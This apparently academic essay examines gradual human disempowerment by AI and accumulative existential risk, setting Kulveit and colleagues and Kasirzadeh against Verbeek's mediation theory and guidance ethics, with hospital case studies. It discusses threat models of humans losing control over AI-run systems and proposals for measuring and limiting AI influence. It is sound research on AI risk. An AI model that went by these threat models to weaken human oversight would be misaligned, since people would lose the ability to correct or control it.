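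AI-generated propaganda, adapted to each person's prejudices, has made sensible public debate almost impossible. A woman who gets a call from her sister can't be sure the caller is really her. Criminals have broken into household devices and combined them into networks that can attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Democracies now watch their citizens nearly as closely as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves in case they are being watched.

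Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and financial systems.

Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable because of automated trading, collapse, and people riot. After years of fabricated news, they trust neither their governments nor each other, which makes order much harder to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail too. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery may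 become impossible.

The scenario gives good reason to think that the same blackout would do more damage in a mistrustful, unequal world than in a healthy one, but its ending is its weakest part. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected. She cites Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere within months. The pandemic is evidence that damage can spread fast and far, but not that it would be permanent, because most of what was disrupted started working again. A simultaneous attack on three continents is also itself a large, abrupt event, so the catastrophe is less gradual than the build-up.

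Both accounts describe slow change, but they end in nearly opposite ways. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the systems that people rely on break down. Kulveit and colleagues describe systems that may work extremely well, with less crime and more output, while people lose their place in them. A long blackout could even interrupt that process, because a country whose AI had stopped would suddenly need human electricians, nurses and farmers, though it would be in serious trouble if nobody had learned those jobs for a generation.

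### Present harms and existential risk

Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative view can reconcile two groups who often talk past each other. One studies harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance, while the other worries about human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, said after leaving Google in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of present harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because present harms can be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. Work against deepfakes today may also help society survive a crisis in 2040.

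Other philosophers have begun to use the distinction. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on it to criticise a model of how humanity might survive AI. She suspects the model leaves something out because many people in AI safety have a narrow idea of how existential threats arise. She thinks allowing for more causes would complicate the model.

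The reconciliation works better for causes than for priorities. Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that not all social harms have existential implications. The Dutch benefits scandal ruined many families but did not threaten the country's survival. It would rank fairly low if such harms mattered only as steps towards collapse, but most people who campaign against discrimination think discrimination matters because of what it does to its victims. Kasirzadeh doesn't deny that, but a charity with money for one project would still have to choose between helping wrongly accused parents and protecting a power grid.

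She also wants researchers to give the accumulation of social harms as much attention as the failure of a superintelligence. Otherwise, she argues, they would miss risks that build up gradually as different systems interact. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one, but we can't tell from this how likely either is. She proposes computer simulations as a next step. To build them, people would at least have to state how strongly they think one harm affects another.

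### Jedlička's objection

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts are technologically deterministic (Jedlička, 2026). His criticism covers both the strong view that technology dictates social change and a weaker one, which accepts that society also influences technology but still attributes most social change to technical progress. He thinks both accounts show a society sliding towards disaster with hardly anyone resisting.

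Jedlička's most specific criticism is that the two accounts contain only positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself, as when a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker produces a howl. He says they contain no negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as when a thermostat switches the heating off because the room is too warm.

That charge is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues spend much of their paper on votes, strikes, boycotts and the threat of revolt, all of which provide negative feedback, and on why AI would weaken them. Kasirzadeh says her graph of rising risk allows for temporary recoveries, and she asks how one could tell when negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. But the charge fits the events in her scenario rather well, because conflict there never improves anything. When citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and when people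 protest after the blackout, they add to the chaos.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on their interpretation of a situation, which may differ from the facts. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, voters who blame AI for layoffs may demand restrictions on it, even if the real cause was weak sales.

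Angry people also organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI so far has included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the Hollywood screenwriters' campaign for rules on its use. Jedlička imagines a later conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

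Intimate relationships could divide people in a similar way. He cites a 2026 study in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, although the robots couldn't speak. Someone who grew up with such a companion might later defend AI, while someone else might feel that machines were managing her and rebel, which psychologists call reactance.

Institutions can send countries down different paths and keep them there. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and once thousands of miles of track had been built to the standard, changing it would have been enormously expensive. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as whether companies release their models openly, to have similarly lasting effects. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws, worker protections and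 control over companies differ.

He calls an abrupt change in society a "social singularity" when people bring it about because they expect a technological breakthrough. The change can come before the breakthrough and even prevent it. A forecast of disempowerment could therefore lead people to prevent it, as a town warned of a flood might build a dam.

These mechanisms make the future harder to predict, but several of them could also speed up disempowerment. AI-loyalists would defend the systems displacing everyone else. Lock-in helps explain why a society that had relied on AI for thirty years might be unable to go back. The Luddites resisted, but the government sent soldiers against them and the machines stayed. Jedlička grants much of this. He says a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted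 them.

His idea of anticipation is a more serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because resistance depends so much on timing. The screenwriters won some limits on AI after a long strike in 2023, when studios still needed people to write scripts. A strike at a studio that no longer hired writers would achieve nothing. People who react to a loss they expect still have something to withhold, which they may no longer have once they feel the loss. Kulveit and colleagues say that humanity would "not necessarily" notice and stop the process. That is reasonable, but it is consistent with many people noticing.

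### Competition as the driving force

Kulveit and colleagues can answer the charge of determinism. They believe that people can still intervene, which a strict determinist would deny. They also attribute the pressure to rivalry between firms and between states, rather than to a logic inherent in technology, and write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

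They support this with Allan Dafoe's work on determinism. Dafoe argued in 2015 that economic and military competition limits what can happen on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a while to make uncompetitive choices. A monastery can do without gunpowder for centuries, but a kingdom whose neighbours have cannon probably can't. A historian of the monastery could therefore be right that people decided freely what to do with technology, even if another who compared kingdoms over three hundred years was also right that nearly all the survivors had cannon.

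Morgan MacInnes and others make a related argument about states in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). In their view, an apparently beneficial invention can leave people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage over more equal ones. Kulveit and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

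This partly answers Jedlička's point about countries taking different paths. Suppose the European Union reserves many jobs for people while another power automates everything it can. If the other power's economy grows much faster, the strongest states will eventually be the ones whose people have the least influence, and the EU will be under pressure to automate too. So the paths may diverge and later converge. War between the blocs might speed up the convergence, since a government at war is less willing to wait for human approval.

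But governments can sometimes overcome competitive pressure. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies profited from them. Cheap substitutes made this easier. The ban on biological weapons is less encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 but secretly kept a huge weapons programme. AI looks more like the second case. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and doing without AI labour could be very expensive.

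Rich welfare states have spent heavily on their citizens for decades without losing out to harsher rivals, but one reason they could afford to is that healthy, educated people make good workers. Whether these states are another counterexample therefore depends on whether states would go on competing through their people. If AI did most of the work, spending on schools and hospitals might bring a country no advantage over its rivals, however much its citizens valued them.

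The forecast is therefore conditional on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most work, and on governments and firms failing to agree on limits. Calling it deterministic is an exaggeration, though the phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", which Jedlička picks out from the paper's conclusion, does make the outcome sound as if it happens by itself.

### Ellul, Winner and technology as a whole

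The idea that a whole technological order might escape human control predates AI. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul set it out in *The Technological Society*, first published in 1954. He wrote about "technique", by which he meant the pursuit of the most efficient method in every area of life, including offices, propaganda and sport as well as factories. He thought that once people know the most efficient way to do something, they have little choice but to use it, because every other way loses out. A freight company that stops waiting for its human planner because a rival's AI is faster would fit his account.

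The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition sympathetically in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and tried to make it more precise. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a school might introduce tests to find out what its pupils have learned, and end up teaching whatever the tests can measure. Winner also wrote about drift, in which innovations have consequences that nobody intended or controls.

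Ellul and Winner look like closer precursors of gradual disempowerment than Ihde or Verbeek do. Both also wrote about technology on the scale of a whole society, where there is no villain and each step seems sensible. Kulveit and colleagues don't mention either of them in their survey of related work, so any influence is undocumented.

Unlike Kulveit and his co-authors, Ellul believed that technique had already escaped human control by the 1950s, in a society where nearly every adult had work to do. The engineers and clerks he described were indispensable to the technical order but had no say in its direction. If he was right, being needed has never given people much control, and the implicit alignment that Kulveit and his co-authors want to preserve was weak to begin with. They could reply that industrial societies developed welfare states, public schools and voting rights. Ellul would probably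 have called those techniques too, which shows how hard it is to find evidence against him. Kulveit and his co-authors at least propose things to measure, such as labour's share of income or the proportion of company decisions that AI makes.

Postphenomenologists defined their approach against theories like Ellul's. In *What Things Do*, published in English in 2005, Verbeek concentrated on two German philosophers, Karl Jaspers and Martin Heidegger. Heidegger had argued that modern technology makes everything appear as stock for people to use. A power plant on the Rhine, for example, turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Verbeek objected that Heidegger starts from a power plant, infers the general outlook that made it possible, and then treats this outlook as if it explained everything about technology. Such a theory explains little about how a power plant differs from a hearing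 aid. Ihde also distrusted such generalisations. Philosophers came to call the shift to studying actual devices and their users the "empirical turn".

The turn was useful, since Verbeek could hardly have noticed how an ultrasound screen affects expectant parents if he had started with the essence of modern technology. But some later philosophers think the school gave up too much. In 2016, Jochem Zwier, Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens argued that postphenomenologists, by focusing on particular devices, had stopped asking how a technological age makes the world as a whole appear to us. Lemmens later called for philosophers to think "big" about technology again because of the climate crisis.

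Driving shows why this complaint is partly justified. A mediation theorist can describe how a woman feels the road through her tyres, reads the speedometer and talks to the satnav. The carbon dioxide from her exhaust plays almost no part in these relations, but emissions from a billion cars help to change the climate. Critics who say that mediation theory neglects power make a similar complaint about what a close study of users leaves out.

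Still, one can study something on a large scale without a theory of its essence. Climate scientists add up emissions from cars, cows and cement works without supposing that these share an essence, and an economist can add up decisions to automate in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues mostly argue like this, from incentives and their combined effects, so Verbeek's objection to Heidegger largely doesn't apply to them. A mediation theorist could more fairly object that they use "AI" for very different things. Software that marks growths on a colonoscopy screen does part of one task, while their argument depends on systems that can take over nearly any task. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they are forecasting what such general systems will do, but then experience with today's narrow tools is only weak evidence for the forecast.

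### What mediation theory rules out

Verbeek's case against the opposition model rules out an outside attacker, but an AI system trained on human writing and part of human life could still turn on people. Neither gradual route needs an outside attacker. Even the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario does so much harm because of the markets, power grids and suspicions that people had already created.

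Mediation theory also gives good reason to distrust forecasts based on the nature of technology. If the same device can have several uses and meanings, nobody can predict its future from its design. Mediation theorists are close to Jedlička here, who expects different societies to interpret AI differently and therefore reach different outcomes. But a forecast can instead be based on competition. A bank could use the same software to help its loan officers or to replace them, and both uses are possible in Ihde's sense. If replacing them is much cheaper, the banks that do it may drive out the others, and then no bank will use the software to help loan officers. Multistability doesn't settle whether this happens, which depends on costs, laws and customers.

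Mediation theory does not rule out an irreversible loss. Verbeek accepts that some changes, such as the arrival of prenatal screening, are permanent. He takes from Foucault the idea that people are free to choose how they relate to such changes, and Foucault thought this freedom could shrink until it hardly mattered. In a 1984 interview, Foucault distinguished ordinary relations of power, which people can resist and sometimes reverse, from "states of domination", in which those relations have become so rigid that the weaker side has almost no freedom. A follower of Verbeek could use that distinction to describe the end of gradual disempowerment without bringing back the opposition model.

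## What each side proposes to do

Verbeek took the term "accompaniment" from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois. An ethicist who accompanies a technology works with the people who design, introduce and use it, and tries to improve it as it develops. Verbeek bases this on a lecture in which Foucault complained of the "blackmail of the Enlightenment", the suspicion that anyone who questioned the Enlightenment was against reason and democracy. Verbeek sees a similar problem in the ethics of technology, where anyone who denies a clear boundary between humans and technology can seem to be giving up on ethics. He responds by adopting Foucault's "limit attitude", which lets people criticise technology from within.

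Verbeek distinguishes governing technology from steering it. People who want to steer technology hope to direct it from outside and protect humanity from its intrusions. Governing it means getting involved while accepting that technologies have dynamics of their own and that people have only limited autonomy in dealing with them. In governing technology, he writes, "we give up the idea that we can control technology".

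People can govern their own relation to a technology too. A doctor who knows that an AI system's diagnosis will sway her might write down her own before she looks, which changes the system's effect on her without changing the system. Designers can do more, and Verbeek wants them to anticipate how a product will influence its users, judge whether that influence is good, and build in the influences they want. He insists that such judgment is part of accompaniment and doesn't turn the ethicist back into a border guard. The main difference seems to be that designers judge the product while they can still change it.

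### Guidance ethics on a psychiatric ward

In *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek*, Verbeek and Tijink (2019) turned these ideas into a workshop method called guidance ethics. They developed it with ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society, and a working group that included IBM, Facebook, Microsoft, several ministries, the police and care organisations. The method shifts the main question from whether to accept a technology to how to deal with it responsibly, according to ECP's *Guidance ethics approach*. Municipalities, the police and health care organisations have since used it, according to *Action Opportunities to Pursue Responsible Digital Care for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (2024).

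One of the original cases was an AI system at the University Medical Center Utrecht, where staff reported hundreds of incidents of aggression a year. The system used anonymised admission notes, incident reports and other records to estimate the chance that a psychiatric patient would become aggressive within, for example, thirty days. In tests, it predicted slightly better than the questionnaires staff used and considerably better than their own judgment. With a good prediction, staff and patient could choose a precaution together, such as medication, more exercise or a relative staying overnight.

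The method has three stages. Participants start by describing the technology and the place where people will use it, in words an outsider can follow. Then they discuss whom it affects, what might happen and which values are at stake. They collect good and bad effects before judging how likely or desirable these are. If someone says a piece of software makes them feel watched, for instance, the underlying value may be privacy or autonomy. Finally, they look for possible changes to the technology, its surroundings and the way people use it.

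In the Utrecht case, one fear was that psychiatrists would trust the system blindly, so one proposal was to hide its score until they had entered their own analysis. Another was a "red button" that patients and relatives could press if they thought a score was plainly wrong. Staff would then ignore the score and go back to the old procedure. Staff would also learn to explain the system as they would an MRI scan, and patients would know that the hospital used it and that they could ask for a second opinion.

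These are good proposals, partly because they are specific. But the department had not yet started using the system, so the manual records ideas and no results. In *Doubt or punish*, Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues (2024) later studied a pilot of an algorithm that predicted violence at two acute psychiatric clinics in the Netherlands, though it may not have been the Utrecht system. The nurses used the scores only to try to reintroduce doubt into them. Acting on a prediction meant treating a patient as dangerous before anything had happened, and the nurses refused to adopt the punitive attitude that came with this. *Doubt or punish* concludes that professionals can hardly base decisions on such predictions without taking on that attitude.

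A method that starts by asking how to use a technology has trouble with objections to using it at all. Hiding the score for a few minutes improves the procedure, but it doesn't address an objection to predicting violence. Verbeek and Tijink say that "no" remains a possible answer if a technology is incompatible with people's values. But a hospital that has built and tested a system before holding the workshop probably won't want that answer.

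Their treatment of Facebook's newsfeed has a similar weakness. Facebook belonged to the working group and supplied the case. The proposals include removing fake accounts, working with fact-checkers and teaching people to recognise fake news. None of them would stop Facebook from ranking posts by engagement, although Verbeek and Tijink call engagement an important factor in the ranking and note that sensational posts may rise as a result.

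A more recent case shows what the method does well. In *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026) describe two three-hour workshops they held, with 17 and 13 participants, on a planned AI model to help doctors judge whether a drug caused a patient's kidney injury. Patients, doctors, pharmacists, data protection officers and AI developers took part. They pointed out that doctors who treat sepsis sometimes knowingly risk kidney damage to save a life, and that doctors may not record a side effect that everyone knows about. A model trained on their records could produce wrong results in both cases. Participants also noted that a 61% probability that an antibiotic caused the injury might matter a great deal for one patient and hardly at all for another.

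The developers probably could not have learned this from the data alone. But Maris and colleagues address many of their recommendations to hospital boards, software suppliers and national bodies, which the participants could only advise.

### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals into four kinds: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems. They acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

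To measure influence, *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes adding new statistics to familiar ones such as labour's share of income. The new ones include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of popular culture that AI creates. The paper also suggests tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. That measure is doubtful, since the Dutch tax office's all-or-nothing approach was easy to understand and still ruined families.

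Measurement seems to have advanced the most of the four since the paper appeared. Sharma and colleagues estimated how often people handed their judgment to a chatbot. Researchers have also used detection software to make a rough estimate of the share of peer reviews at a large conference that were AI-generated. Neither estimate measures how much influence people have over an institution. The fraction of company decisions that AI makes would be a closer measure, but firms would first have to agree on what counts as a decision.

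The proposed limits include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems can own, or keep them from acting on their own in certain fields. Governments could also tax AI revenue and use the money to subsidise human work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because companies and countries will have strong reasons to get round them.

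To strengthen people's influence, the paper proposes faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that people be able to understand what AI produces in law and science, better forecasting tools, and AI "delegates" that argue for people's interests. For example, a delegate could read every planning notice in a town and object on behalf of a tenant who has no time to. It would have to represent her accurately, unlike the chatbot that misstated a woman's views about the forest. Some people already use chatbots to deal with institutions, but those whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed generally didn't feel that this gave them more power over the government or the labour market.

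Aligning whole systems is the least developed idea. Kulveit and colleagues want to study how many AI systems, companies and governments behave together, perhaps with methods from ecology and institutional economics. They admit they lack a compelling picture of what success would look like. Sahoo's simulations of government policy, published in 2026, are a small step towards the models this would require, but they haven't produced a tested remedy.

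### A hospital buys software for its nurses

Suppose a hospital short of nurses wants to buy an AI system that would monitor all its intensive care patients and tell each nurse where to go next. In a doctoral thesis, Carboni (2025) describes fieldwork in an intensive care unit that wasn't yet using a dashboard developers had designed for it to manage nurses' attention. While two nurses sat talking in the corridor, an alarm kept signalling that a patient's heart had stopped. They silenced it because the monitor also showed that the patient had blood pressure, so the sensor had to be faulty. When the alarm went off again later, both were in other patients' rooms and couldn't see the blood pressure reading, so they rushed out to check.

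A guidance ethics workshop would be a good place to discuss that alarm. Participants would ask when the software should interrupt a nurse, whether she can overrule it, and what patients and their families should know about it. They might propose a screen in each room with enough information to recognise a false alarm. They might also question the reason for buying the software. Carboni argues that attempts to make nurses more efficient often treat their quiet moments as waste, although nurses use them to investigate readings that don't fit together.

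Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would ask what happens if the hospital wants to stop using the system after five years. Would it still have nurses who could run the unit without the system? Who would own the records? She would also ask how many decisions the system makes without anyone's approval, whether the hospital plans to train fewer nurses, how many other hospitals depend on the same supplier, and whether a nurses' strike would still matter.

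The workshop could easily miss these questions. It and workshops at fifty other hospitals might each approve the system on sensible conditions, without anyone noticing that one company now directs the nurses in all of them. NL AIC's *A platform for ethical guidance of AI and digitalisation in society* (2021) quotes Tijink as saying that people who focus on technological development soon start thinking in "doomsday scenarios". That is a fair reason to begin with a particular ward, but someone still has to examine the combined effect across all the hospitals.

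Verbeek and Tijink also recommend small, continual improvements, but gradual disempowerment could happen through such steps. If the hospital compares each version of the software only with the previous one, it may give up a great deal without deciding to.

The other approach could miss what happens at the bedside. If an inspector measures the share of decisions that a human approves, a nurse who taps "accept" two hundred times in a shift will get a perfect score, while one who silences an alarm because she has spotted a faulty sensor may look careless.

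The two sets of questions would work better together. Nurses and patients could identify the decisions where human judgment makes a difference. The hospital could then record how often nurses go against the system's advice on those decisions and what happens when they do. It could occasionally run the unit without the system, as some doctors recommend for colonoscopy, and insist on a contract that lets it take its data if it leaves. If other hospitals published the same figures, a regulator could see a trend that wouldn't be visible in any single ward.

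This would take nursing time, and the hospital is buying the system because it is short of nursing time. The hospitals most likely to become dependent may therefore be the least able to check. There may also be no formal purchase at which to ask these questions because, as Carboni notes, AI tools often enter clinics through pilots and other informal routes. A hospital would do better to agree on the records and exit terms before the pilot starts.

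### Is influence enough?

Kulveit and colleagues want to improve humanity's ability to "proactively steer the course", but Verbeek rejects the idea of steering. If people never controlled technology, a programme to preserve their control seems to rest on a mistake.

Part of this conflict is about wording. Verbeek denies that people can direct technology from a position outside it. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that people have some influence over economies, cultures and states today. In their conclusion, they hope that humans will "retain genuine influence", which is less than control.

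Both sides could accept influence as an aim. People have influence over a system if what they want affects what it does. They don't need complete command of it, and the technologies they live with can partly shape what they want. Verbeek and Tijink mention a bank that met strong opposition when it wanted to sell its customers' anonymised data. The customers didn't run the bank, and online banking may have changed what they thought of as private, but they could still set conditions.

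Almost anything can satisfy a weaker aim. A hospital could hold a workshop, accept one suggestion about the colour of the screen and announce that its nurses had influenced the system. Influence protects people only if it lasts and extends to important decisions, including the decision to stop. Verbeek has reason to agree, because his limit attitude involves asking whether an arrangement could be different, and that possibility matters little if nobody can change the arrangement.

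The two sides would still disagree about general limits. A law against AI systems owning property sets a boundary in advance, which sounds like a border guard's work. Verbeek doesn't dismiss all such work. *Guidance Ethics as Enabling Infrastructure*, Verbeek's slides for a talk on AI and nuclear technology, lists "negative ethics", which sets boundaries and protects people from harm, alongside positive ethics and guidance ethics. But participants in a guidance workshop can reject only the application they are discussing, after they have discussed its effects. A limit meant to prevent gradual disempowerment might have to apply while each application still looks harmless.

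Dorrestijn (2015), in *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves*, gives mediation theorists a reason to take that worry seriously. He agrees that technology influences people everywhere, but he thinks Verbeek treats this influence as an answer in ethics when it is the problem of ethics. In an example he takes from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, a hotel attaches a heavy weight to its room keys, and guests hand them in because the weight is a nuisance, without feeling any duty to do so. Latour concluded that people delegate morality to things. Dorrestijn thinks ethics should also ask whether this influence is acceptable and how people could change it. Otherwise, he warns, ethics would amount to submitting to technology, which he doubts Verbeek intends.

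The criticism is a little unfair to accompaniment, since Verbeek does ask what mediations do and whether they could be different. Dorrestijn's second point is harder to answer. Ellul and Heidegger also believed that technology profoundly shapes human life, and he thinks they differ from later philosophers mainly in how they judged that influence. A better theory of mediation therefore can't show by itself that someone's fear of technology is misplaced. A mediation theorist could accept everything Kulveit and his co-authors say about how AI changes people and still have to decide whether to be alarmed.

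Dorrestijn's own proposal is about how people live with these influences. Like Verbeek, he takes his idea of freedom from Foucault, and he cites ancient practices such as keeping a diary or talking to a mentor. A nurse could note each time she followed the software against her judgment. That might preserve her skill, and the hospital might learn from her notes that something was wrong, but they wouldn't stop it from replacing her.

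### Local choices and worldwide limits

Suppose the workshop persuades the hospital to keep more nurses than its software supplier recommends. Its care may be better, but it will cost more. If insurers send their patients to cheaper hospitals, the hospital may soon have to reverse its decision. Verbeek and Tijink see part of this problem, noting that customers in health care have little purchasing power because insurers do the buying, and that digital platforms tend towards monopoly. Governments can impose conditions, but Verbeek and Tijink consider legislation slow and imprecise, so they also want designers to think about values early on. That should help if a designer has overlooked the nurses, but it will help less if she knows about them and her competitors sell a cheaper product designed without regard for them. Longo and Kudina's advice to design for "productive friction" has the same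 weakness.

Local participation is more likely to succeed if its results bind all competitors. Hospitals could negotiate with suppliers together, or a nurses' union could negotiate an agreement that sets minimum staffing levels at every hospital. Countries would still compete with each other, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will depend on international coordination.

But negotiators who know nothing about hospital wards could easily write a useless limit. If a treaty required a human to approve every critical decision in health care, someone would have to define which decisions in an intensive care unit are critical, and whether a nurse tapping "accept" counts as approval. If the negotiators didn't know enough about wards to settle this, hospitals could comply without changing what they do. Other limits require less knowledge of this kind. A government could forbid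 AI systems to own property without studying hospitals, although a tax on AI revenue would need some way to separate that revenue from the rest of a company's income.

The Montreal Protocol combined a worldwide limit with detailed knowledge of how people used the banned chemicals. Governments took advice from panels of technical experts and allowed exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. Nurses and patients could advise on a limit on AI in a similar way. But nobody can yet test for human influence the way inspectors can test a canister for a banned chemical. Governments that wanted a treaty limiting AI would first need the measurements that Kulveit and his co-authors propose, and they would need nurses and patients to tell them whether those measurements matched what happens on the wards.
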